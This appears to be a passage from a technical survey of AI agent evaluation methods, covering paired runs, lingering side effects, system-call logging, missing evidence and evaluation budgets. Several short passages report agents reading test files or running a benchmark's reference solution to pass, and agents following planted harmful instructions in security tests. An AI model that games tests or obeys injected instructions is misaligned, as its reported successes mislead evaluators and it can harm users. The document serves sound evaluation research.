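For example, if agents succeed half the time, σ² is 0.25. With 100 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 percentage points without pairing and 5.0 points with pairing at ρ = 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual significance level, experimenters need about 392 runs per group without pairing, or 196 pairs. Forking also avoids repeating the shared steps. If an episode has 40 steps and the fork comes after step 30, a pair takes 50 steps instead of 80.

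But ρ = 0.5 is only an illustration, and experimenters have to measure the correlation for their own task. Suppose the change has no effect and the two copies proceed independently after the fork. Then ρ is the share of the outcome's variance that the saved state already determines:

ρ = Var(p)/σ²,

where p is the chance of success from a given state. If every saved state leaves the agent with a 50% chance, ρ is 0 and pairing doesn't improve the precision at all. If half of the states leave an 85% chance and the other half 15%, ρ is 0.49.

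The correlation therefore depends on when the fork happens. Early in an episode, most outcomes are still open, so ρ is probably low. Later, ρ is higher, but the change being tested may come too late to affect the outcome. ρ can even be negative if the copies compete for something, such as a username on a shared site, which makes the comparison less precise than one between separate runs.

A pilot can estimate ρ by forking a number of states, changing nothing, and running both copies to the end. With a 50% success rate, a correlation of 0.5 means that the outcomes differ in a quarter of the pairs, compared with half if they were unrelated. A pilot with 50 pairs would give only a rough estimate of ρ, to within about 0.25 in either direction. The same pilot can also reveal a faulty setup. If the second copy succeeds less often than the first, the cause may be an expired session or a shared file.

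Saving the state may itself affect an episode. Guo and colleagues tested an agent on computer games and found that it scored higher when they took snapshots, even when it could not go back to them. They had warned that snapshots might change the game's timing, though chance could also explain some of the difference. It is therefore safer to compare two restored copies than to compare a copy with the original run. Experimenters should save both copies equally often and choose at random which one gets the change. Planarian deliberately leaves the agent's memory of failed attempts in the conversation after a rollback. This helps the agent avoid repeating a mistake, but in a paired comparison both copies need the same history.

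The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs forked from one run share its early decisions, so they give less information than ten pairs from ten runs. Experimenters can take one pair from each run, or group the pairs by run in the analysis. With one pair per run, they don't need to assume a value of ρ when analyzing the results, because the spread of the observed differences reflects it.

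## Effects that outlast a run, and the logs that reveal them

Work that an agent queues with an outside service, such as a refund, can finish after the run ends. Casheekar and Tangirala tested how this affects the run's own score and, separately, the next run's score. They replayed fixed tool calls without a language model, so the agent's actions could not vary, and changed only when the evaluator scored a run and whether runs shared a service.

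### The same actions under three scoring rules

In each run, the calls send a small local web service a request to write a value. The service acknowledges the request and applies the write after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. The run ends at the acknowledgement, which can come before the write is applied.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested each delay 50 times under each of three scoring rules. Snapshot scoring reads the service's state immediately. Reconciliation waits until the write reaches its final status, then reads the state. Verified cancellation requests cancellation of any pending write, confirms that the write can no longer take effect, and then reads the state.

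| Scoring rule | Successes without a delay | Successes with a delay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 25% |
| Reconciliation | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 | 100% |
| Verified cancellation | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 25% |

The score at the endpoint differed from the score after completion in all 150 delayed trials. Snapshot scoring and cancellation both give 25%, but under snapshot scoring the 150 writes recorded as failures later succeeded. Under cancellation, the writes never took effect, so the failures are real, although the evaluator caused them.

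A judge reading the transcripts would see the same request and the same acknowledgement in every run. If the judge approved all 200 runs, those approvals would match the answer key in either 50 cases or all 200, depending on the scoring rule.

A second test used pairs of runs. Run A scheduled a write to a service, then run B started with fresh task files and set the service to its own value. B succeeded if that value was still there when the evaluator scored the run. When both runs used the same service state, A's write was delayed in 150 of 200 pairs, and it replaced B's value in all 150. In the other 50, A's write finished first and B's set-up overwrote it.

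Two remedies reduced the 150 failures to zero. One gives each run its own namespace, so the service stores A's and B's values under different keys. The other is a verified reset, in which the evaluator waits for A's write to finish, restores the service's initial value and checks it before B starts. B was also unaffected when A wrote nothing or when B ran first, which confirms that A's write caused the failures.

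As with the refund, waiting settles A's outcome but does not protect B. Separate namespaces protect B, but a wait is still needed to settle A's outcome. The verified reset works only because it includes that wait.

The evaluator can also leave the service shared and count each pair of runs as one observation. This turns 400 runs into 200 observations and prevents double counting, but A still spoils B in 150 pairs. Without such grouping, pass^k is not meaningful, because the attempts it is computed from must be independent.

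Casheekar and Tangirala set the delays themselves, and A changed B in 75% of pairs because three of the four delays were above zero. These counts therefore don't estimate how often such problems occur. The repetitions show only that the timing was stable.

Effects have carried over from one run to another in real evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes a test in which later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left on a public website, where resetting the sandboxes could not have removed it.

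### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also checked whether readers can find out how benchmarks handle these problems. They reviewed the papers and official documentation of ten benchmarks, including WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench and τ-bench, as of 15 August 2026.

| What the public sources describe | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a reset restores, or what state runs deliberately keep | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
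| What happens to unfinished work before scoring | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Why runs count as separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

τ-bench and ToolSandbox are the only two benchmarks where unfinished work isn't a concern, because their tools are Python functions that complete their changes before returning. In RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research, agents can start long computations, but the public sources don't cover what happens to those still running when time is up. For OSWorld, the sources describe how the virtual machine returns to its snapshot but don't cover services outside the machine. SWE-bench has a time limit for tests and a clean-up option, but the sources don't specify whether every process the tests started has ended before grading.

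One reviewer assigned all the codes, and nobody repeated the coding independently, though an appendix gives the source and reason for each code. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the benchmarks to illustrate different ways effects can outlast a run, so the proportions don't apply to benchmarks in general. A missing rule doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because the software may contain undocumented safeguards.

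### What the agent's own record leaves out

Evaluators can't wait for work to finish if they don't know about it. The usual record of a run is the trajectory, the agent program's own log of messages, commands and results. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that the trajectory's smallest unit is a single action. If the agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script read, the programs it started or the servers it contacted. In one of their runs, an agent checking a bibliography for invented references made 35 connections to a reference database to look up seven titles, all within a single step of the trajectory.

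AgentSpy records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. It records them for the agent and every process the agent starts, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent reports. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar monitoring in security tests, logging new processes, file changes and network connections alongside the agent's own steps. It grades separately whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it completed the task. Agents that caused no harm had often failed to recognise the attack, so a judge of recognition needs a different answer key from a judge of the outcome.

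Monitoring can also reveal successes that the agent did not earn. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model combinations in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests. In six of them, all with the same model, the agent had read the test files in at least one run. In two, it had run the benchmark's reference solution. Like the copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, these runs need a second label.

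System-call logs have gaps too. AgentSpy leaves out most operations on files that are already open, to keep the logs manageable. The log shows that a program opened the refund policy for writing, but finding out what the program wrote requires a saved copy or a state diff.

Logs can also miss a change that does harm only later. In AgentSpy's security test, agents carried out planted harmful instructions in 18 runs, and the detection rules missed four of them. In all four, a script had added an outside address to the project's Git settings, which would do harm only if someone later sent code there. Waiting would not have helped, because the change was already complete. To find such a change, the evaluator has to compare the settings before and after the run.

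No single log is enough, therefore. For the refund task, experimenters would need roughly the following:

| What to log | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The agent's messages and actions, with times | Did the agent check eligibility before it issued the refund? |
| Tool results, exactly as the model received them | Did the agent misread the order, or did the tool return the wrong one? |
| The process tree, showing which program started which and when each ended | Was a script still running when the evaluator scored the run? |
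| File and database changes | Did the agent open a second ticket or edit the policy? |
| Network requests and responses | Did the payment service accept the request? |
| Job handles, the identifiers of queued work | Did the transfer go through afterwards? |
| The image's hash and all package versions | Can another laboratory start the same task from the same software? |

Tool results need particular care because an application can send information that never reaches the model. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate a computer, logs the application serving a page and the model receiving it as separate events. It checks whether a run was valid before scoring it, so that a page that never reached the model doesn't count as the agent's failure.

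For the last row, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that benchmarks pin and publish the versions of the operating-system image, the applications and the agent program's packages. It also recommends reporting the evaluation date and the hardware that served the model, because readers can't reconstruct the run's speed and cost without them.

### A record of unfinished effects

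A complete log may contain thousands of events, but only a few of them can still affect a score after the run. Casheekar and Tangirala propose collecting those few in an open-effects record. The evaluator adds an entry whenever an action starts an operation or creates a resource that could remain active, change later or reach another run.

Suppose the refund task requires the money to reach the customer within 24 hours. The agent requests the refund, the payment service queues it, and the run ends. The entry could then look like this:

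| Field | Entry at the endpoint |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 17, refund task 4 |
| Initiating event | Step 9, at 10:02:14: refund of $40 on order 1001 |
| Resource and controller | A transfer, controlled by the payment service |
| Observation handle | Transfer T-8841 |
| Effect status | Pending |
| Possible transition | Completion, failure or cancellation, within 24 hours |
| Cross-run scope | Run 18 will use the same customer account |
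| Verification | At 10:03:00, the payment service reported the transfer as queued |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved |

The handle lets the evaluator query the payment service directly instead of relying on the agent's description. Without it, the evaluator might search for a $40 refund to that customer and find one from a different run.

At 10:40, the evaluator looks up T-8841 and finds that the transfer has completed. The status changes to terminal success, and run 17 can receive its final label. But the refund is still in the customer's account, so the evaluator has to restore and check the account before run 18, or give run 18 a different account. If run 18 has already happened, the disposition becomes "runs grouped", unless the analysis models the connection between the runs. The disposition describes only how the analysis treats the effect and doesn't change the status of the transfer.

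Sometimes the evaluator can assign a final label while an effect is still pending. If the agent had requested $60 instead of $40, run 17 would fail whether or not the transfer went through. But the transfer could still change the account during run 18, so a final label for run 17 doesn't mean the two runs are isolated.

Tool wrappers, process monitors and transaction logs can create entries automatically, and the agent can report others. An empty record suggests that a run left no effects only if the places where effects could arise were monitored. AgentCanary's monitoring, for example, can reveal a process that is still running, but Casheekar and Tangirala found no general rule in the AgentCanary paper for ending pending actions before scoring.

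### When saved evidence can't settle the outcome

If experimenters keep too little evidence, nobody can check their labels later. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, 2026) reviewed stored records from five benchmarks against checklists based on each benchmark's own definition of success. It labelled a run Evidence Pass if the files supported success, Evidence Fail if they contradicted it, and Unknown if they were not enough to tell.

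With P passes and U unknown runs among N, the share of successes that the evidence allows lies between

P/N and (P + U)/N.

The lower bound treats every unknown run as a failure and the upper bound treats every one as a success.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
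| tau3-retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide mainly because the stored files often lack the phone's state after the run. The percentages are consistent with 82 runs, where the evidence supports success in 13, contradicts it in 28 and is insufficient to decide in 41. Gao and Zhou released only 41 AndroidWorld tasks because of the cost, so the range may not hold for the whole benchmark.

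The problem with tau3-retail, a set of shop tasks, is different. Its reported score is six points above the top of the range, so missing evidence can't explain the gap. The stored records contradict some of the reported successes, for instance by showing that a required action had failed.

AppWorld's records were sufficient to decide whether each run passed its tests, but those tests can still be too lenient. Abrich's edited runs, for example, passed them despite containing duplicate requests.

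Unknown runs make a judge's measured accuracy uncertain in the same way. Suppose 50 of 100 episodes are unknown, and a judge is right about 45 of the 50 that the evidence settles. The judge's accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Experimenters could report 90% accuracy on the settled episodes alone, but those may be easier to judge because they left clearer evidence.

Ruiqi Gao (2026) also records undecided cases in *AgentEval*, labeling each of an agent's obligations as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Two of the 32 runs in one test were interrupted, and Gao kept them in the record.

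*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 widely used code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. In most cases, the software dropped failures without any visible count.

Leaving out missing submissions can change a score considerably. In public results on SWE-bench Verified, the agent SWE-agent submitted no solution in 50 of 500 runs, and another agent, Agentless, in four. If each had solved 200 tasks, both would score 40.0% with missing submissions counted as failures. If the software left them out, SWE-agent would score 44.4% and Agentless 40.3%.

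Masters and colleagues propose publishing each run's full record with the scoring rule and a list of everything the score leaves out. Researchers can then use old records to answer new questions. In one existing collection of safety tests, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses labelled safe based on their text came with forbidden tool calls. Experimenters could use those runs to test whether a judge checks more than the text.

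### What logging costs

Monitoring seems to lengthen most runs by at most a few per cent. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a monitor that tracks which process changed which file, added 0.2–3.5% in a test that repeatedly started programs and read, wrote and renamed files. *AgentLoupe* (2026) measured two monitors on three coding tasks. AgentSight, which matches system events to the model's messages, added 1.7–4.5%, and AgentLoupe itself added 4.5–8.0%. One reduced version of AgentLoupe appeared to make a task 0.1% faster, so differences this small are probably noise.

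Bühler and colleagues ran each of 12 tasks ten times with AgentSpy's monitoring tools and ten times without them, and found no significant difference in run time. The median run was faster with monitoring on eight of the tasks, which can only be chance. Ten runs per condition can detect only large effects, and confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200. The result therefore doesn't rule out a slowdown of a few per cent, which could cause extra timeouts on tasks with strict time limits, so experimenters should use the same monitoring in every condition they compare.

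Storage varies far more. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the files that eight agent frameworks left behind after identical question-answering tasks. They also measured the size of the trajectories that 108 systems had published for SWE-bench Verified. Masters and colleagues give sizes for their exported records, and *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) gives sizes for a Minecraft run.

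| Record of one run or task | Size |
|---|---|
| τ-bench, exported record | 91 KB |
| SWE-bench Verified, published trajectories | 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB |
| Question answering, the seven frameworks that saved anything | 0.32 to 5.10 MB |
| MAESTRO, timing and process data from several cooperating agents | 4.0 MB |
| Minecraft run of 12,000 steps, full-resolution images only | 720 MB |

Some of the larger text records are mostly repetition. Suppose each step adds m bytes to the history, and the framework saves the whole history again after every step. After n steps, it has written

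m(1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1)/2

bytes, so a run ten times as long takes up almost 100 times the space. Yu and colleagues tested this with an agent that read the same 2 KB file 200 times. Saving each reading once would take 0.4 MB, and the formula gives about 40 MB. The framework LangGraph left 323 MB, probably because it also stored messages and saved more than once per reading.

Storing each distinct piece of data once, under its hash, made the question-answering records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. All 310 files passed the checks after restoration.

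A record's size is a poor guide to its contents. The frameworks CrewAI and OpenAI Agents each kept about a third of a megabyte per task. Yu and colleagues could use the OpenAI Agents files, but not CrewAI's, to reconstruct the conversation the model received at each step.

Images are harder to leave out. The Minecraft run's other stored episode data took only 46 MB, so dropping the full-resolution images would save most of the space. But when *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* removed the screenshots from agents' records, one judge model changed 12 of its verdicts and another changed 13. The judges also caught only about half as many cases where a benchmark's grader had wrongly failed the agent. If experimenters delete screenshots to save space, a judge's mistakes may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than poor ability.

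## Which cost limits the number of episodes

Monitoring adds at most a few per cent to the cost of most runs, so it rarely determines how many episodes experimenters can run. Machines, model tokens and people's time cost more, in proportions that vary widely across the seven cases.

| Case | What the reset restores | How long it takes | What stays uncontrolled | What experimenters can keep | Who maintains it |
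|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, τ-bench, Thinkingbox | All database records | The time to reload the records | The simulated customer's wording | Tool calls and the final database | The authors, who write the applications and tasks |
| WebArena | A website and its database | From 2 seconds to about 90, depending on the setup | Page-loading times, leftover cookies | Network traffic and the final database | The authors, and each laboratory that runs the sites |
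| SWE-bench | Code and packages | Start-up took 31–48% of task time on the similar SWE-rebench | The clock, outside servers | The agent's patch and the test results | The authors, and groups that rebuild the images |
| OSWorld | A virtual machine's disk, then open windows and files | The time to revert the machine and run the set-up steps | Live websites, accounts, machine speed | Screenshots, actions and video | XLANG Lab, with reports from its users |
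| Terminal-Bench | A task's container | The time to start a container | Machine speed, web pages | Files for regrading, from version 3.0 | The Terminal-Bench team |
| DeltaBox | A repository and a running process | 2 milliseconds | Files elsewhere, outside services | A saved state for each step | Whoever runs its modified Linux file system |
| Casheekar and Tangirala's replay | A service's value, once pending writes finish | Up to 250 milliseconds of waiting | Services that don't report when work ends | The final status of each write | The experimenters |

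A fast reset doesn't make a benchmark cheap, because people still have to build the applications and write the tasks.

### A budget for episodes

If N is the number of episodes that experimenters can afford, then

N = (B − C_build − C_upkeep) / (c_machine + c_tokens + c_check).

B is the total budget. C_build is the cost of preparing the tasks and getting the sandbox to work, and C_upkeep is the cost of repairs during the project. The other three terms are costs per episode. c_machine is the rent for the sandbox, including the time it spends resetting. c_tokens is the cost of running the agent's model, and c_check is the cost of checking the outcome or having a judge read the episode.

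Time sets a separate limit:

N ≤ P × T / t,

where P is the number of sandboxes that run at once, T is the time available, and t is the time that one episode occupies a sandbox, from the start of the reset to the end of scoring. If people read every episode, their working hours set a similar limit. The lowest of these limits applies.

### What the machines cost

Desktops need the heaviest sandboxes, but they can be cheap to rent. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OSGym*, describe a system that runs more than a thousand desktops at once. They compared three rented machines:

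| Processor cores | Memory | Desktops per machine | Cost per desktop per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 192 GB | 36 | $2.10 |
| 96 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.78 |
| 88 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.23 |

The first machine costs about $76 a day and the second about $100, which are the products of the last two columns. The second therefore provides 3.6 times as many desktops for about a third more money. Desktops can share processor cores because they are rarely busy at the same moment. On a large server, memory therefore runs out first, and memory is much cheaper than processors. The third machine is cheaper still because its processor costs less to rent.

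OSGym also saves disk space with block-level copy-on-write, the method WEBSERV uses for websites. Each desktop has a 24 GB disk, so 128 full copies take 3.1 TB. Sharing blocks reduces this by 88%, to 366 GB, and shortens disk preparation from 30 seconds to 0.8. The desktop still has to boot after that, so OSGym starts its desktops in advance and resets them between tasks.

In a test with 1,024 desktops, OSGym produced 2,863 runs in 121 seconds, or about 1,420 a minute. One desktop would have needed 32 hours. These times exclude setting up the machines. Renting the machines cost $43, or 1.5 cents per run. At the prices in the table, running 1,024 desktops for 121 seconds costs between $0.33 and $3, so most of the $43 must have paid for time outside the measured period.

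When this many desktops run at once, some crash. OSGym gives each desktop its own manager program so that one failure doesn't stop the others. By default, it retries a failed step up to 10 times and moves the task to another desktop if the first can't continue. Qin and colleagues report that the system recovered by itself even when every desktop had crashed at the start. However, retries could corrupt the ground truth. If a click on "Refund" takes effect but the reply times out, the retry may refund the customer twice, and the answer key will attribute the error to the agent. Experimenters should therefore log every retry.

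Coding sandboxes are lighter, but they can spend much of their time starting up. Zheng and colleagues found that 55–60% of the time in 144 SWE-rebench tasks passed outside the model. Starting the container and the agent program took 31–48% of the total, and running tools took 13–24%. These figures exclude the time to download the large container images. Most of the start-up time went into changing the ownership of files in those images. If start-up were ten times as fast, the same machines could produce 1.4 to 1.8 times as many episodes.

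Choi and colleagues found that tools took 39% of the time on three coding benchmarks and that the model took most of the rest. Their breakdown has no category for start-up. If start-up is excluded from Zheng and colleagues' results too, tools took 20% of the time with one model and 35% with the other, so the two studies' results are closer than they seem.

They also disagree about what limits the number of parallel copies. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 128 GB of memory can hold 32 to 64 agents, because each may need 2–4 GB at its peak, while more than 60% of the processor capacity stays idle. Choi and colleagues ran agents side by side on a 24-core machine. SWE-bench used all the processor capacity when two new requests arrived per second, while another benchmark, BigCodeBench, reached the disk's write-speed limit first. Experimenters who want more copies should probably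 run a small batch of their own tasks before they pay for more memory.

### What the tokens cost

In most evaluations the model costs far more than the sandbox. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, at the prices of 24 September 2025. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the same leaderboard's records and reports a median cost per task of $0.18 for competitive programming and $3.26 for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, the cheapest combination of model and agent program cost $0.08 per task and the most expensive cost $32.

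More recent figures for SWE-bench Verified are lower. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of all 500 tasks for three leading models in June 2026. The totals range from $715 to $935 per model, or $1.43 to $1.87 per episode. Short episodes can cost much less. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a trial run of a coding task that cost 11 cents.

Token prices differ between models and fall quickly. According to *TraceBench* (2026), a million input tokens cost $5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.30 for MiniMax M2.7. The older Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 for the same amount in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, who also note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

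The number of tokens an episode will use is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost because every call resends the conversation. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task.

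Failed episodes may also use more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that every model failed with 230 that every model solved. The failed tasks took more tokens, with GPT-5 using less than half a million more per task and Kimi-K2 about two million more. Experimenters who need many failures to test judges may need to budget for more tokens.

Shi and colleagues propose saving tokens by stopping runs early. A small program, trained on other agents' runs, predicts the outcome after each step and ends the run when its confidence in the prediction is high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs, saved 26% of the steps, and predicted the outcome with 95% accuracy. This is useful for comparing agents, but a predicted outcome isn't ground truth, and a judge would see an incomplete episode.

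### Two worked budgets

The first example is a test of human judges with 1,000 desktop episodes. The second is a set of 100,000 short coding episodes for training a model. A dagger (†) marks an assumed number, and both examples assume that anyone's work costs $50† an hour.

| Term | 1,000 desktop episodes | 100,000 coding episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 290 hours: $14,500 | 60 hours plus $1,360: $4,360 |
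| Upkeep | 60 hours†: $3,000 | 60 hours†: $3,000 |
| Machine | 30 minutes† at $2.10 a day: $0.044 each, $44 in all | 8 minutes at $2.10 a day†: $0.012 each, $1,167 in all |
| Tokens | $1.84† each, $1,840 in all | $0.11† each, $11,000 in all |
| Checking | 15 minutes† of a judge's time: $12.50 each, $12,500 in all | 15 minutes† for one episode in 1,000†: $0.0125 each, $1,250 in all |
| Total | $31,884 | $20,777 |

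Both examples include 40 hours† to set up the benchmark, because Kapoor and colleagues report that setup could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. In the desktop example, people also check 250† existing tasks for an hour each, about the rate at which OSWorld's developers worked before its release. The coding example uses tasks with planted bugs, like SWE-smith's, which took 20 hours and $1,360 to make. The 8 minutes are close to the median in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The token prices come from Kapoor and colleagues and from the 11-cent trial run, but they are assumptions here because neither source measured these tasks.

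People's time makes up 94% of the desktop budget, tokens 6%, and machines about 0.1%. Tokens make up 53% of the coding budget. If the coding agent used a leading model at $1.43 per episode, tokens would cost $143,000 and make up 94% of a much larger total.

The next table shows how many episodes the same budgets buy after a tenfold fall in token prices or reset times. It assumes the reset takes 5† of the desktop episode's 30 minutes and 40%† of the coding episode's time.

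| Change | Desktop episodes | Coding episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Token prices fall tenfold | 1,130 | 382,000 |
| Reset times fall tenfold | 1,000 | 103,000 |

Faster resets save more time than money. On 128 sandboxes†, the faster reset cuts the time for the coding episodes from 104 hours to 67. The desktop episodes take 10 hours on 50 sandboxes†, but the judges need 250 hours to read them. Five judges† who each read for 25 hours a week† would finish in two weeks, however fast the desktops reset.

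The coding result changes if developers train their own model. They then pay for graphics processors by the hour, even while the processors wait for sandboxes. Dong and colleagues calculate the share of time in which the processors work as

U = (T_gen + T_train) / (T_sandbox + T_gen + T_train),

where T_sandbox is the time needed to create the sandboxes, T_gen the time the model spends generating its actions, and T_train the time it spends learning from them. They measured the three times separately and got 95–97% for DeltaBox, 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox. At 47%, the processors wait for more than half of the time that developers pay for. If the 11 cents per episode included that much waiting†, a tenfold faster reset would reduce them to 5.8 cents, and the budget would buy about 173,000 episodes instead of 103,000.

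Developers can avoid the wait by continuing to train while new sandboxes start, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. With 64 attempts per training step, Dong and colleagues calculated that the attempts would be 0.81 versions old with DeltaBox, 1.58 with E2B and 2.71 with CubeSandbox.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Whether 1,000 episodes are enough depends on the size of the difference that experimenters want to detect. Suppose that agents succeed 48.5% of the time under one condition and 51.5% under another. A single outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.2498 in both groups. With n independent episodes in each group, the standard error of the difference is

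√((0.2498 + 0.2498)/n).

As in the comparison of whole benchmark runs, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level requires a difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting 3 points equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 0.4996 / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

episodes per group, or 8,700 in total. At the per-episode costs in the examples, these would cost about $125,000 for desktops with human judges and about $1,200 for short coding tasks, before building and upkeep. If experimenters divided the 1,000 desktop episodes evenly between two groups of judges, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points.

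Comparing two judges takes fewer episodes if both read the same ones, because episodes on which both are right or both are wrong don't contribute to the difference in accuracy. If exactly one judge is right on 20%† of the episodes, about 1,740 shared episodes are enough to detect a 3-point difference.

### Why repeats add less than new tasks

The calculation requires independent episodes, and 20 attempts at one task are not independent evidence about tasks in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation. Tasks differ in difficulty, and attempts at the same task differ by chance. If agents attempt each of m tasks K times, the variance of the average score is

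(V_between + V_within/K)/m.

More attempts reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. The table applies these values to 1,000 episodes.

| Tasks × attempts | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 250 × 4 | 2.2 points | 500 |
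| 50 × 20 | 4.3 points | 136 |

Even with unlimited attempts, a set of tasks is equivalent to at most three independent episodes per task. Reaching 4,350 independent episodes would take at least 1,450 tasks, about four times as many as OSWorld has. Qin and colleagues' 2,863 desktop runs came from 244 written tasks. Those runs would be equivalent to about 625 independent episodes if the difficulties were spread evenly† and each task had the same number of runs†.

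Similar tasks cause the same problem. Miller measured it on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Coding tasks from one project, or tasks made from one template, may overlap in the same way.

The problem is smaller when experimenters compare two agents on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty between tasks cancels out. If they want to draw conclusions only about those tasks, V_between doesn't matter.

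But new tasks cost more than repeats. If preparing a task costs c_task and each attempt costs c_episode, the formula for the variance gives the number of attempts per task that makes the standard error smallest for a given budget:

K = √((V_within/V_between) × (c_task/c_episode)).

In the desktop example, a task costs $50† to check and an episode costs $14.38, so two or three attempts per task are best. If a program did the checking, an episode would cost $1.88 and seven attempts would be best. SWE-smith's tasks cost about 5 cents each, which is less than a single attempt, so one attempt per task is best.

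Experimenters may still want more attempts to get both a success and a failure on the same task. If an agent succeeds with probability p, two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 but only 18% at p = 0.1. Experimenters can therefore save money by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. Ndzomga tested this for ranking agents and found that using only tasks with past success rates of 30–70% removed 44–70% of the tasks and kept the rankings nearly the same. The smaller set predicted the agents' full scores less well. Also, a judge who does well on these tasks may not do equally well on very easy or very hard ones.

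### Whether upkeep runs out before machine time

For realistic desktop tasks, human upkeep probably limits the number of episodes before machine time does. About ten people spent two months repairing OSWorld, or at most 3,200 hours. At $50† an hour, that labor would cost $160,000, enough to rent desktops for about 3.7 million half-hour episodes. Even a quarter† of that sum would pay for about 900,000 episodes.

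At $1.84 in tokens per episode, a $160,000 repair costs as much as the tokens for about 87,000 episodes. Only a project with fewer episodes would spend more on such a repair than on the model. The number of episodes matters because token costs grow with every episode, while upkeep grows with the number of tasks and the length of the project.

Sandboxes other than desktops also need upkeep. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, an update to OpenAI's interface broke several agent programs at once. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. Epoch AI says the largest source of evaluation errors is faults at the companies that serve the models. It found cut-off answers, wrong length limits and ignored settings, and says finding a reliable provider is laborious and costly. Qin and colleagues can run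 a thousand desktops, but they say that writing the tasks and scoring rules is still a limitation.

By contrast, tree search and training reuse each task many times, so preparing a task adds little work per episode. In Dong and colleagues' searches, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the time on the older sandboxes, and repairing tasks would not have reduced that time. Training also needs many sandboxes at once. Dong and colleagues report that DeepSeek's training platform runs more than 380,000.

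The cost of tokens can limit the number of episodes before people's time or machine time does. Kapoor and colleagues already had the tasks and machines to test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, but they did not run the test because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.
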